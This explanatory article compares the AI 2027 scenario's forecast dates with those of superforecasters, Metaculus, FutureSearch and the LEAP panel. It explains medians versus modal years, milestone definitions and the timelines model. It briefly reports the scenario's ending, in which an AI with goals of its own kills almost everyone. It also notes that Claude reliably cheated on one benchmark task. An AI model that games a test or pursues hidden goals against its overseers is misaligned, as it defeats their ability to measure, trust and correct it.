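# AI 2027's dates compared with superforecaster, crowd and expert-panel forecasts

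## What AI 2027 predicted and how to read a forecast date

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published the scenario *AI 2027* online in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the coding at a leading AI company in March 2027 and far outperforms the best humans at every mental task by December. Many other forecasters gave later dates, some by a few years and some by decades. Part of that gap is real disagreement about AI, and part comes from readers comparing different kinds of date, or dates for different events, as if they were the same.

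Four people wrote the content of AI 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Eli Lifland specialises in forecasting AI capabilities, Thomas Larsen came from AI safety research and policy advocacy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their drafts in a livelier style. Kokotajlo was already known for a year-by-year forecast up to 2026, published in 2021, which Alexander judged mostly right in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Some of the events it got wrong happened earlier than predicted. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022.

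### The story

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that stands in for whichever real one is ahead. In 2025 its AI agents are clumsy and expensive. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help, so it makes a week and a half's progress each week. AI 2027 calls this ratio the AI R&D progress multiplier, and much of the plot is about its increase.

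In January 2027 the multiplier reaches three. In February Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, which tightens the race between the US and China. In March OpenBrain develops the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier rises only to four, because of bottlenecks elsewhere and diminishing returns to extra coding labour.

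The multiplier reaches ten by June. The superhuman AI researcher arrives in August and extends the March system's superhuman ability from coding to all the thinking in AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. By September, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. In November it has an AI that is vastly better at research than any human. Superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows in December, nine months after the superhuman coder.

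The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing despite signs that its AI has goals of its own, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and, with a fair amount of luck, keeps control of its AI. The forecast dates compared here all fall before the split or close to it.

AI 2027 is less confident about events from 2027 onward than about earlier ones. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI's own contribution to research starts to drive the trends, and AI 2027 estimates that the events of that year could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than written, so they could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

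### The likeliest year and the median

Careful forecasters do not believe in a single date. They spread their probability over many years and then quote one number from the spread, and it makes a lot of difference which number they quote. Take an invented forecast from early 2025 for some AI milestone:

| When the milestone arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 10% | 10% |
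| 2027 | 13% | 23% |
| 2028 | 11% | 34% |
| 2029 | 9% | 43% |
| 2030 | 8% | 51% |
| 2031–2035 | 21% | 72% |
| 2036–2050 | 18% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | – |

The modal date is 2027, the most likely year. The median date is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050, with a 10% chance on each side. All three describe the same forecast. The median is later than the mode because almost half the probability is spread thinly over the years after 2030.

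This forecaster's most likely year is 2027, but they give it only a 13% chance and put the odds that the milestone comes after 2027 at more than three to one. The median and modal dates can also move separately. If ten points of probability shifted from 2029 and 2030 into the 2040s, the median would jump to 2033 while the modal date stayed at 2027.

A forecast date can also depend on conditions. In *Timelines Forecast*, the technical supplement on when the superhuman coder would arrive, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed no large catastrophe, no serious supply disruption and no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. A forecaster who expects one of those could agree with them about the technology and still give a later date. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a different condition. It asked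 people for the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the survey defined it, would exist before 2100, and then for the year they expected it if it did. Someone who answers "80%" and "2050" has given only a 40% chance (half of 80%) to 2050 or earlier, so their median without that condition is later than 2050.

### What the authors themselves expected

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, his co-author on the supplement, built two models, and 2027 was one of the most likely years in both. In Lifland's version of the more detailed model, the most likely year was 2027, but the median was December 2028. After he allowed for factors the models left out, his final median for the superhuman coder was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to some time after 2050. Jurkovic's final median was 2028. So when AI 2027 came out, Lifland, one of its main authors, thought its central event would more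 likely than not happen at least two and a half years later than in the story.

Kokotajlo's forecast was closer to the scenario's dates. His median was around 2027 when the team began writing, but it moved to 2028 between the summer of 2024 and publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's launch post. The team kept the original dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and, Alexander admitted, "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland gave a similar account in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, saying that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant reworking much of the text.

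Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would go more slowly in about four futures out of five. The invented forecast above gives a 23% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, so the forecaster likewise thinks there is about a three-in-four chance that arrival comes later than in a story set in that year. A one-in-five chance of something this large deserves a good deal of thought, so it is reasonable to write a scenario about arrival in 2027 without expecting it to happen then.

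Many readers understandably took away the second claim anyway. The year is in the title, the introduction calls the scenario the authors' "best guess", and the month-by-month chapters, with figures for revenue and electricity use, look like a prediction. The AI Futures Project did not add a note near the top of the page until 22 November 2025, explaining that 2027 had been the modal year and that the authors' medians were somewhat later. Lifland told AXRP that the name had contributed to a stronger fixation on dates than the team had expected, and that some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median. He did not entirely regret this, because he thought many readers had rightly come to take an early arrival more seriously.

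Some newspapers made the reverse mistake when the authors published later medians at the turn of 2026. They compared the new medians with the old modal year and reported a large retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* by laying out the medians over time, which had moved gradually. The forecasts had moved later, but part of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics.

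### The other forecasters

Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition, so the comparison is not simply between AI insiders and skilled forecasters. Before publishing, the team also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for independent estimates, and three of them together put the superhuman coder at 2033.

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can enter a probability or a date, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute instead chooses its respondents. Since June 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, alongside a group of superforecasters and a sample of the public. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert,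 found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years. It also concluded that none of the forecasts was especially reliable, which matters when one group's forecast is used to judge another's.

In these surveys, "superforecaster" is roughly a qualification based on past forecasting accuracy. Most superforecasters finished in about the top 2% of a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015. Others qualified later through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck alone does not explain their scores. But the tournament questions were mostly about elections, conflicts and economic figures within the next year or so. Nobody has a comparable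 record on questions about technology decades away, because hardly any such questions can be scored yet.

### METR's time horizon

Nearly all the arguments about these dates refer to a measurement called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, keeps a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It runs an AI model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. Models succeed at nearly all the tasks that take a person under a minute, and do worse as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%, which in METR's early figures was about a fifth as long.

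A one-hour horizon at 50% means that the model has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. The model itself may need only a few minutes. AXRP host Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, pointed out to Lifland that the human times come from people who finished the task. If one person in ten thousand can do a task, and that person does it in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task.

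In early 2025 the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was 15 minutes. By May 2026 METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That is about twelve times longer, though METR had released a new version of the measure in between. When the scenario was published, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since the start of 2024. The AI Futures Project estimated that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 handle software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. Forecasters can't tell from the trend alone how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace the engineers.

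*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI 2027 team's newest dates, from November 2026, which are closer to the original scenario than the team's previous ones. The table gives median dates except where it gives a likely year, and the forecast events differ from row to row.

| Forecaster | Spring 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
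| Eli Lifland | Superhuman coder: 2030 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
| FutureSearch, three forecasters | Superhuman coder: 2033 | – |
| Metaculus community | – | AGI as Metaculus defines it: 2033 (February 2026) |
| LEAP, AI experts | Panel not yet running | AGI as LEAP defines it: 2050, if it comes before 2100 (April–May 2026) |
| LEAP, superforecasters | Panel not yet running | AGI as LEAP defines it: 2047, if it comes before 2100 (April–May 2026) |

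## The events that the forecasts date

Kokotajlo's 2027 date is for an AI that can replace the researchers at an AI company, while the LEAP experts' 2050 date is for a product on general sale that outperforms most professionals at nearly every kind of desk work. Some of the 23-year gap must come from this difference in events, and the same problem affects most comparisons between these forecasters.

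### The milestones, roughly from easiest to hardest

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a Metaculus question, sets the lowest bar. It requires a single system to pass four tests. The system must pass for a human in a typed conversation under the rules of the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot contest. It must score 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths section, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms. A typical college-educated person could do all of this. But a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen far more than ten SAT papers, so an extremely useful AI could still fail.

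The Automated Coder is a much harder milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has a more exact definition, which requires the AIs, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, to get the coding done as fast as the human engineers would with no AI help. This condition is weaker than the name suggests, because AIs could meet it while still being worse than people at parts of the job, which would give the company good reason to keep some engineers.

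AI 2027's superhuman coder does the same kind of work, but much faster and in far greater numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic required that the company be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers on 5% of its computing budget, with each agent completing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 1,000 research engineers would need 30,000 such agents, which together would do as much coding as 900,000 copies of its best engineer. The agents must be able to code in every researcher's area of expertise to implement experiments, but they do not have to choose which ones to run. Lifland and Jurkovic still expected the first superhuman coder to be at least as good at choosing experiments as the median researcher at a leading company.

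The efficiency requirement makes the forecast noticeably later. Lifland estimated that, at the 2024 pace of progress, it would take 6.9 months to get from an AI with all the necessary skills at human cost and speed to one that met the 30-times conditions. Jurkovic estimated 6 months and FutureSearch estimated 13.5. The team relaxed this requirement in December 2025, when it made the Automated Coder its headline milestone. The April 2025 dates are therefore for a harder event than the 2026 dates, and the extra difficulty probably adds half a year or more.

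A Superhuman AI Researcher is also skilled at setting research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, which Lifland and colleagues call research taste. They say AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In their model, AI reaches it when its research taste matches that of a company staffed only by humans, all as skilled as the top researcher.

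LEAP's AGI must be more broadly capable than that test requires, since an AI could pass the test and still be bad at law or at reading a floor plan. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The AI is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so any improvement they later make by using AI does not raise the standard. A footnote in the same post summarises the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is harder than the question requires.

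TED-AI, the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard is defined in the forecasting model through a thought experiment in which someone brings the system back to the present day and gives it the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system would then have to be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the US, though not all at once. It would have to be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power. TED-AI is probably a harder milestone than LEAP's AGI because it requires a higher level of skill, but LEAP's AGI is stricter in other ways, since it has to cover every occupation and meet the cost limit.

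Metaculus's full AGI question does not fit on this ladder. The criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for a play-money betting market, again describe one unified system that meets four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine.
- It averages at least 90% on a broad multiple-choice exam, with no subject below 75%.
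- It solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.
- It can control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do every remote job would fail if it could not assemble the car. A system that met all four conditions might still be unable to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea, so it might not be able to do most remote jobs.

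### Where the system has to exist, and who decides

The forecasts also differ in what has to happen after someone builds the system, and in which futures they cover.

| Milestone | Where the system must exist | What settles the date | Condition on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (April 2025) | Inside the leading company | No formal test | No catastrophe, serious supply disruption or deliberate slowdown |
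| Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher, TED-AI | Inside a company is enough | No formal test | Progress as fast as is technically feasible (explicit since August 2026) |
| Metaculus's two questions | Publicly announced | A ruling that the system meets the written criteria | None |
| LEAP's AGI | On sale | More than half of the panel agrees that it exists | For the date: that this happens before 2100 |

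A company can have a system for a while before the public does. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate this lag at 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has the superhuman coder in March and sells only a smaller, cheaper version in July. A company could withhold a dangerous system for longer, but lags of this size explain only months of the gap between forecasters, and the gap with LEAP is decades long.

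The rule for deciding whether the event has happened could matter more. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that this is a historical claim, which is quite different from measuring AGI and finding that Astra passed. If a forecast had been about company announcements, it would have been hard to decide whether the remark counted. In October 2025, alongside Anthony's question, Metaculus had one on whether a major lab would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI, and the crowd gave it 1%. Brockman's remark does not settle either of Metaculus's main questions, which depend on written criteria, or LEAP's, which depends on the opinions of a few hundred people. Those people might take years to agree, especially as the definition requires them to judge every non-physical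 occupation.

Nobody has the job of judging when the AI 2027 team's milestones have been reached. The test for the Automated Coder is whether a company would rather lose its human engineers or the AI, and no company is going to fire its engineers to find out. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, similarly argued that it will be hard to tell when AIs could first keep AI research going without people, however slowly, because nobody would hand over the research to AIs that could barely manage it. Two careful observers could therefore disagree by a year about when the Automated Coder arrived, even in hindsight.

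The conditions on AI 2027's forecasts were unclear until recently. The April 2025 forecast assumed no slowdown, yet its final medians were also supposed to reflect geopolitics and the wider economy. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their supporting documents had implied an allowance for non-technical delays, while some of the forecasters were assuming no such delays. Since then, all their forecasts have been for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for everything else that could happen. In October 2025, the factor with the most votes on Anthony's question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, which the April 2025 forecast excluded as a catastrophe or a supply disruption.

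For example, a forecaster might give the Automated Coder a 50% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance to a slowdown that would delay it beyond that date. Their overall chance is then 35% (half of 70%), so their unconditional median is later than 2028. The authors themselves argued in November 2026 for an industry-wide pause. If they get one, the condition on their forecast won't be met, and nobody will learn whether the date was right.

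Removing LEAP's condition that AGI arrives before 2100 also makes the experts' date later. They gave that condition an 80% chance of being met, so their overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057, which widens the gap with the AI 2027 team by roughly seven years. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

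### How many years a change of milestone adds

Cotra warned that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median number of years until it arrives. She guessed that AIs would be able to keep AI research going without humans within a couple of years. Perhaps two years later, losing the AIs would slow research more than losing all the people. Within another year, human researchers would be a net hindrance. Someone could reasonably call any of these "automated AI research", so the same beliefs could produce an answer of two years or five.

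When the same people forecast two milestones, the gap between their dates shows roughly how much the choice of milestone affects a forecast. For the AI 2027 team, the gap is small. According to a reader who went through the December 2025 model with the team and summarised it in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland's median time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. TED-AI comes before superintelligence, so the step from the Automated Coder to TED-AI should be shorter still. By November 2026, the forecast dates were even closer together. The team expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

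The medians on Metaculus's two questions were further apart in October 2025 than in July 2026. In October 2025 they were 17 October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for the four-condition AGI, five years and eight months apart. In July 2026 they were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, just over three years apart. The crowds answering the two questions are not identical, but they are similar in size and presumably overlap a lot.

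In April 2026 Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030, about 20 years before the LEAP experts' conditional date for AGI. LEAP's milestone is harder, and the spacing between milestones in the authors' forecasts suggests that this accounts for two years of the gap, leaving about 18. Using the spacing in Metaculus's forecasts instead leaves 14 to 16 years. On either estimate, the difference in definitions explains less than a third of the gap.

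The problem with this calculation is that the forecasters also disagree about the spacing between milestones. AI 2027 puts its milestones close together on the assumption that an AI that automates coding will speed up the research that leads to the next one. Small changes to that assumption affect the spacing. Lifland wrote in a comment for the AI Futures Project that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence lengthened from 1 year to 1.75 years when he used his own estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves instead of Kokotajlo's and changed nothing else. In the December 2025 model with Lifland's settings, before he adjusted for what the model left out, that step took five years in the median run.

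The LEAP panel seems to expect much slower progress to AGI. Its median expert thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and its median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups put AGI about twenty years after that. Eight-hour tasks are well short of the Automated Coder, for which Kokotajlo thought in April 2026 that AI would need to handle year-long tasks. The panel's answers are therefore consistent with an Automated Coder in the early 2030s, close to Lifland's date, or in the 2040s. If it is the early 2030s, nearly all of the twenty-year gap between Lifland's Automated Coder date and the panel's AGI date comes from comparing different events, and the actual disagreement is about how quickly AGI follows once AI can do the coding.

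In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. 80,000 Hours noted that occupations consist of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people react to the wording.

### Different dates for the same event

Some of the forecasters disagreed even when they dated the same event. FutureSearch's forecasters dated the same superhuman coder as Lifland and Jurkovic, under the same conditions and in the same months, and their median was three years later than Lifland's and five years later than Jurkovic's. The comparison covers only five people, and their 80% intervals overlap heavily, but differing definitions cannot explain the gap.

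Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, disagree by a similar amount. In April 2026 they used the same definition and model, but Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was two years later. A few months earlier, Lifland had estimated that the whole step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would also take two years.

80,000 Hours found three groups that had forecast Metaculus's four-condition AGI, and their dates give the widest spread for any single definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave it a 25% chance by about 2047. In 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting team that Lifland helps lead and that follows AI closely, gave it about the same chance by 2029. In January 2025 the Metaculus community gave it a 25% chance by 2027. The superforecasters and Samotsvety used the same definition, so none of the 18 years between their dates comes from the definition.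 Some of the gap comes from when they answered, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out and Samotsvety's own dates moved considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023.

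## The April 2025 model, run by its authors and by FutureSearch

The three-year gap between FutureSearch's and Lifland's forecasts is unusually easy to trace because FutureSearch used Lifland's model. They shared most of the arithmetic and differed on a few inputs.

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The more detailed one starts from the date when AI masters a benchmark of AI research tasks, then estimates how much longer AI would take to become a superhuman coder. Lifland trusted the second model considerably more, and it was the only one FutureSearch used.

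### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler model starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. The doubling time was a compromise between METR's slower trend since 2019 and the faster one suggested by a few data points since 2024.

Lifland and Jurkovic agreed on those two numbers but disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

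A ten-year horizon is less strange than it sounds. Lifland thought that an AI could probably do the job if it could reliably complete projects that take the best engineers six months. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people METR timed were competent newcomers to the code, not top experts who already knew it. So he expected an AI to need a much longer horizon on METR's scale to handle six months of real work. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers manage a horizon of only about 90 minutes, which suggests that AI could beat people at a lot of coding long before its horizon reaches years.

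With 2,000 working hours in a year, going from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes about 16 doublings, and going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's month and a half takes ten. At 4.5 months per doubling, that is 73 months for Lifland and 45 for Jurkovic.

Lifland put a 45% chance on the horizon growing faster than exponentially, and Jurkovic put 40% on it. In those runs of the simulation, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. (Both also gave a 10% chance to each doubling taking 10% longer.) The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4, and n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total. Lifland's 16 doublings therefore take 37 months instead of the 73 they take under steady doubling, and Jurkovic's ten take 29 instead of 45. This reduces the difference due to their disagreement over the required horizon from 28 months to 8.

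The total can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings are needed. So anyone who accepts this curve and these inputs must expect an AI with an unlimited time horizon by the end of 2028, whatever they think the superhuman coder requires. The choice between the two curves therefore matters more than almost anything else in the simpler model.

Lifland and Jurkovic then added a median of four months to make the AI cheap and fast enough. The estimates up to this point assume that progress continues at its 2024 rate. The calendar time would be shorter, because AI speeds up AI research along the way. They assumed that half of the progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. Lifland's median estimate was that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived, which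 makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast (the average of 8.5 and 1). Jurkovic's figure for algorithmic progress was 5.5.

With Lifland's median inputs and the published speedup formula, the superhuman coder requires 77 months of progress if the doubling time stays constant. That progress takes about 40 calendar months, which puts the superhuman coder in mid-2028. If doubling times shrink, it requires 41 months of progress, which takes about 21 calendar months and ends around the end of 2026. Both dates subtract a little time because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. Lifland's full simulation, which mixed the cases and drew each input from its range, had a median of August 2027.

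### From RE-Bench to the superhuman coder

The more detailed model starts with RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research engineering tasks from METR, such as making a piece of code run faster or fine-tuning a small language model. Each task has a continuous score. The median person scores 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. In early 2025 the best AI result was about 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, counting only the best of several attempts at each task. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the tasks because models could do well on one by luck and Claude reliably cheated on the other.

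They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts and roughly what they thought the best person could average. To forecast when AI would reach that score, they fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, assuming scores would level off at around 2. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

Each forecaster entered a range of dates into the simulation, which did not use that curve directly. Lifland and FutureSearch both used an 80% interval from September 2025 to the start of 2031, with a midpoint around the end of 2026. Jurkovic used August 2025 to November 2026, with a midpoint about a year earlier.

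An AI that saturates RE-Bench is still far from being a superhuman coder. The benchmark's tasks involve about 500 lines of code, need little background knowledge, and come with a scoring function that immediately shows whether the AI's last change helped. Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven remaining gaps, ordered so that an AI that crosses one can also do everything before it. The table gives each forecaster's median in months of progress at the 2024 rate, with the 80% interval in brackets.

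| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects of up to about a month, changing up to 10,000 lines, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Change more than 20,000 lines in files totalling more than 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
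| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several connected codebases | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Work on the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Meet the 30-times conditions | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
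| Other | Overcome obstacles that nobody has listed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The estimate for the time-horizon gap came mostly from the METR trend. Lifland thought that an AI saturating RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours and would need one of roughly two weeks to cross the gap. That requires five doublings, at a median of about three months each. FutureSearch's estimate for this gap, which had the best data, was five months shorter than Lifland's. FutureSearch was more pessimistic mainly about gaps for which there was hardly any data.

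The sums of the medians are useful for comparing the forecasters, but they understate how much progress the model requires. Lifland's median for feedback loops, for example, is 6 months, but his interval runs from 1 to 45 months. When several estimates are this lopsided, a very long delay in any one of them can outweigh short delays in all the others, so the median of the total is higher than the sum of the medians. This effect would disappear if the gaps were perfectly correlated, but Lifland and Jurkovic set the correlation at 0.7, which only reduces it.

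Turning the sums into dates requires including AI assistance again. With Lifland's medians, 42.5 months of progress take about 22 calendar months. The superhuman coder would then arrive about 22 months after the end of 2026, in autumn 2028, close to the simulation's median of December 2028.

The same conversion turns FutureSearch's 74.6 months into about 38 calendar months, which gives a date around the start of 2030. FutureSearch's median from the model was two years later, in January 2032. Some of the difference probably comes from the lopsided ranges and some from another assumption in the model. Lifland and Jurkovic expected growth in computing investment to slow from 2029, because training costs could not keep rising at the same rate, and growth in the number of researchers to slow at around the same time. In Lifland's median case, AI crosses the last gap just before the slowdown, but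 in FutureSearch's it is still crossing the later gaps when the slowdown starts, so the remaining progress takes more calendar time.

### Why FutureSearch's gaps were longer

Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, said the biggest disagreement was over work without ready feedback, which accounts for 12 of the 32 months between FutureSearch's total and Lifland's. Lifland thought that an AI able to finish month-long projects must already have handled many steps without feedback on whether it was right, so working from vague instructions should not be much harder for it. He was unsure, and noted that he had repeatedly been surprised by how fast AI improved on easily checked tasks and by how little difference this made in the real world.

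FutureSearch expected the skill to carry over much less. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs about three times. Much of what the agents achieved came from adjusting the starting settings and checking the score, which is impossible when there is no score. In a company, the goals are also unclear, because dozens of people want different things and change their minds.

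Schwarz also gave a rough argument that training an AI to do a task that takes a person six months would probably take at least six months, because researchers would need about that long to produce examples of the task or check the AI's attempts. This seems right if people have to judge every result. But a company can prepare many examples at once, and an AI can attempt in days what takes a person months, so the length of the task may not set a minimum training time.

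Jurkovic came closest to measuring this, using METR's comparison of tidy tasks with messier ones. On tasks of less than an hour, AI did as well on the messy ones as it had on the tidy ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was 7 months. His final estimate was much lower, at three months, partly because he too thought an AI that could complete long projects would already have closed much of the gap. FutureSearch estimated 18 months, which is longer than either lag. The evidence suggests that Jurkovic's estimate is low, but doesn't settle the question.

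Lifland and FutureSearch also disagreed about how far to extend a trend when estimating the gap for large codebases. Lifland assumed that the amount of code an AI can handle doubles along with its time horizon. Going from the first milestone to the second took about two doublings, or six months, which he halved because nothing else about the tasks was getting harder. FutureSearch thought a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of task from a small change. An AI might have to learn it from artificial training examples, and good examples of that size could be very hard to make.

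The cost-and-speed gap is easier to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by a median factor of 50 a year. At that rate, a 30-fold reduction takes about ten months. FutureSearch expected the price to fall by a factor of only about ten a year, so the same reduction would take almost 18 months. Lifland also expected agents to need fewer and fewer steps for the same task, and he relied partly on RE-Bench results in which the cost had fallen even faster than in Epoch's data.

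In December 2025 Lifland added a note saying this calculation was mistaken. He had assumed that the 30-fold increase in speed would mostly come with lower costs, but the company also needs enough copies of the AI running at that speed. The correct calculation would have given about 23 months from Epoch's data and about 8 months from the RE-Bench data, instead of the 6.9 months he used. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months lies between the two, so FutureSearch was probably closer on this gap.

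FutureSearch allowed almost 15 months for obstacles that nobody had listed. Schwarz thought the most likely one was coordination. Even if people choose the research direction, a team of AI agents still has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results.

All three then moved their dates later to allow for things outside the model. Jurkovic went from 2027 to 2028, Lifland from 2028 to 2030, and FutureSearch from January 2032 to November 2033. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) later gave technical bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention as reasons for its longer forecast. Some of FutureSearch's adjustment may therefore be for a government slowdown, which Lifland and Jurkovic had excluded. The within-model dates do not have this problem, and they are still three years apart.

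### How independent the review was

FutureSearch was most useful as a reviewer because it put its own number on every gap and published its reasons. But it did not test the framework. It adopted the sequence of milestones and the date for saturating RE-Bench, and Schwarz praised the method as clever. Kokotajlo and Lifland had explained their models to the FutureSearch team in person in Berkeley before the team made its own version. FutureSearch is also listed as a co-author of the supplement.

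The group was also very small. Schwarz counted two full-time forecasters, two on contract and himself. The published results combine forecasts from three people, and the gap estimates come from only two. So one forecaster with an unusual view of feedback loops could move the result by a year.

A flaw in the framework would affect every forecast made with it. For example, an AI might cross several gaps at the same time, in which case adding up the time for each gives too late a date. Or some part of the job might not improve along with the rest, in which case even FutureSearch's date is too early. The comparison shows that reasonable differences over a few inputs can produce three years of disagreement, but it gives little outside support for the dates.

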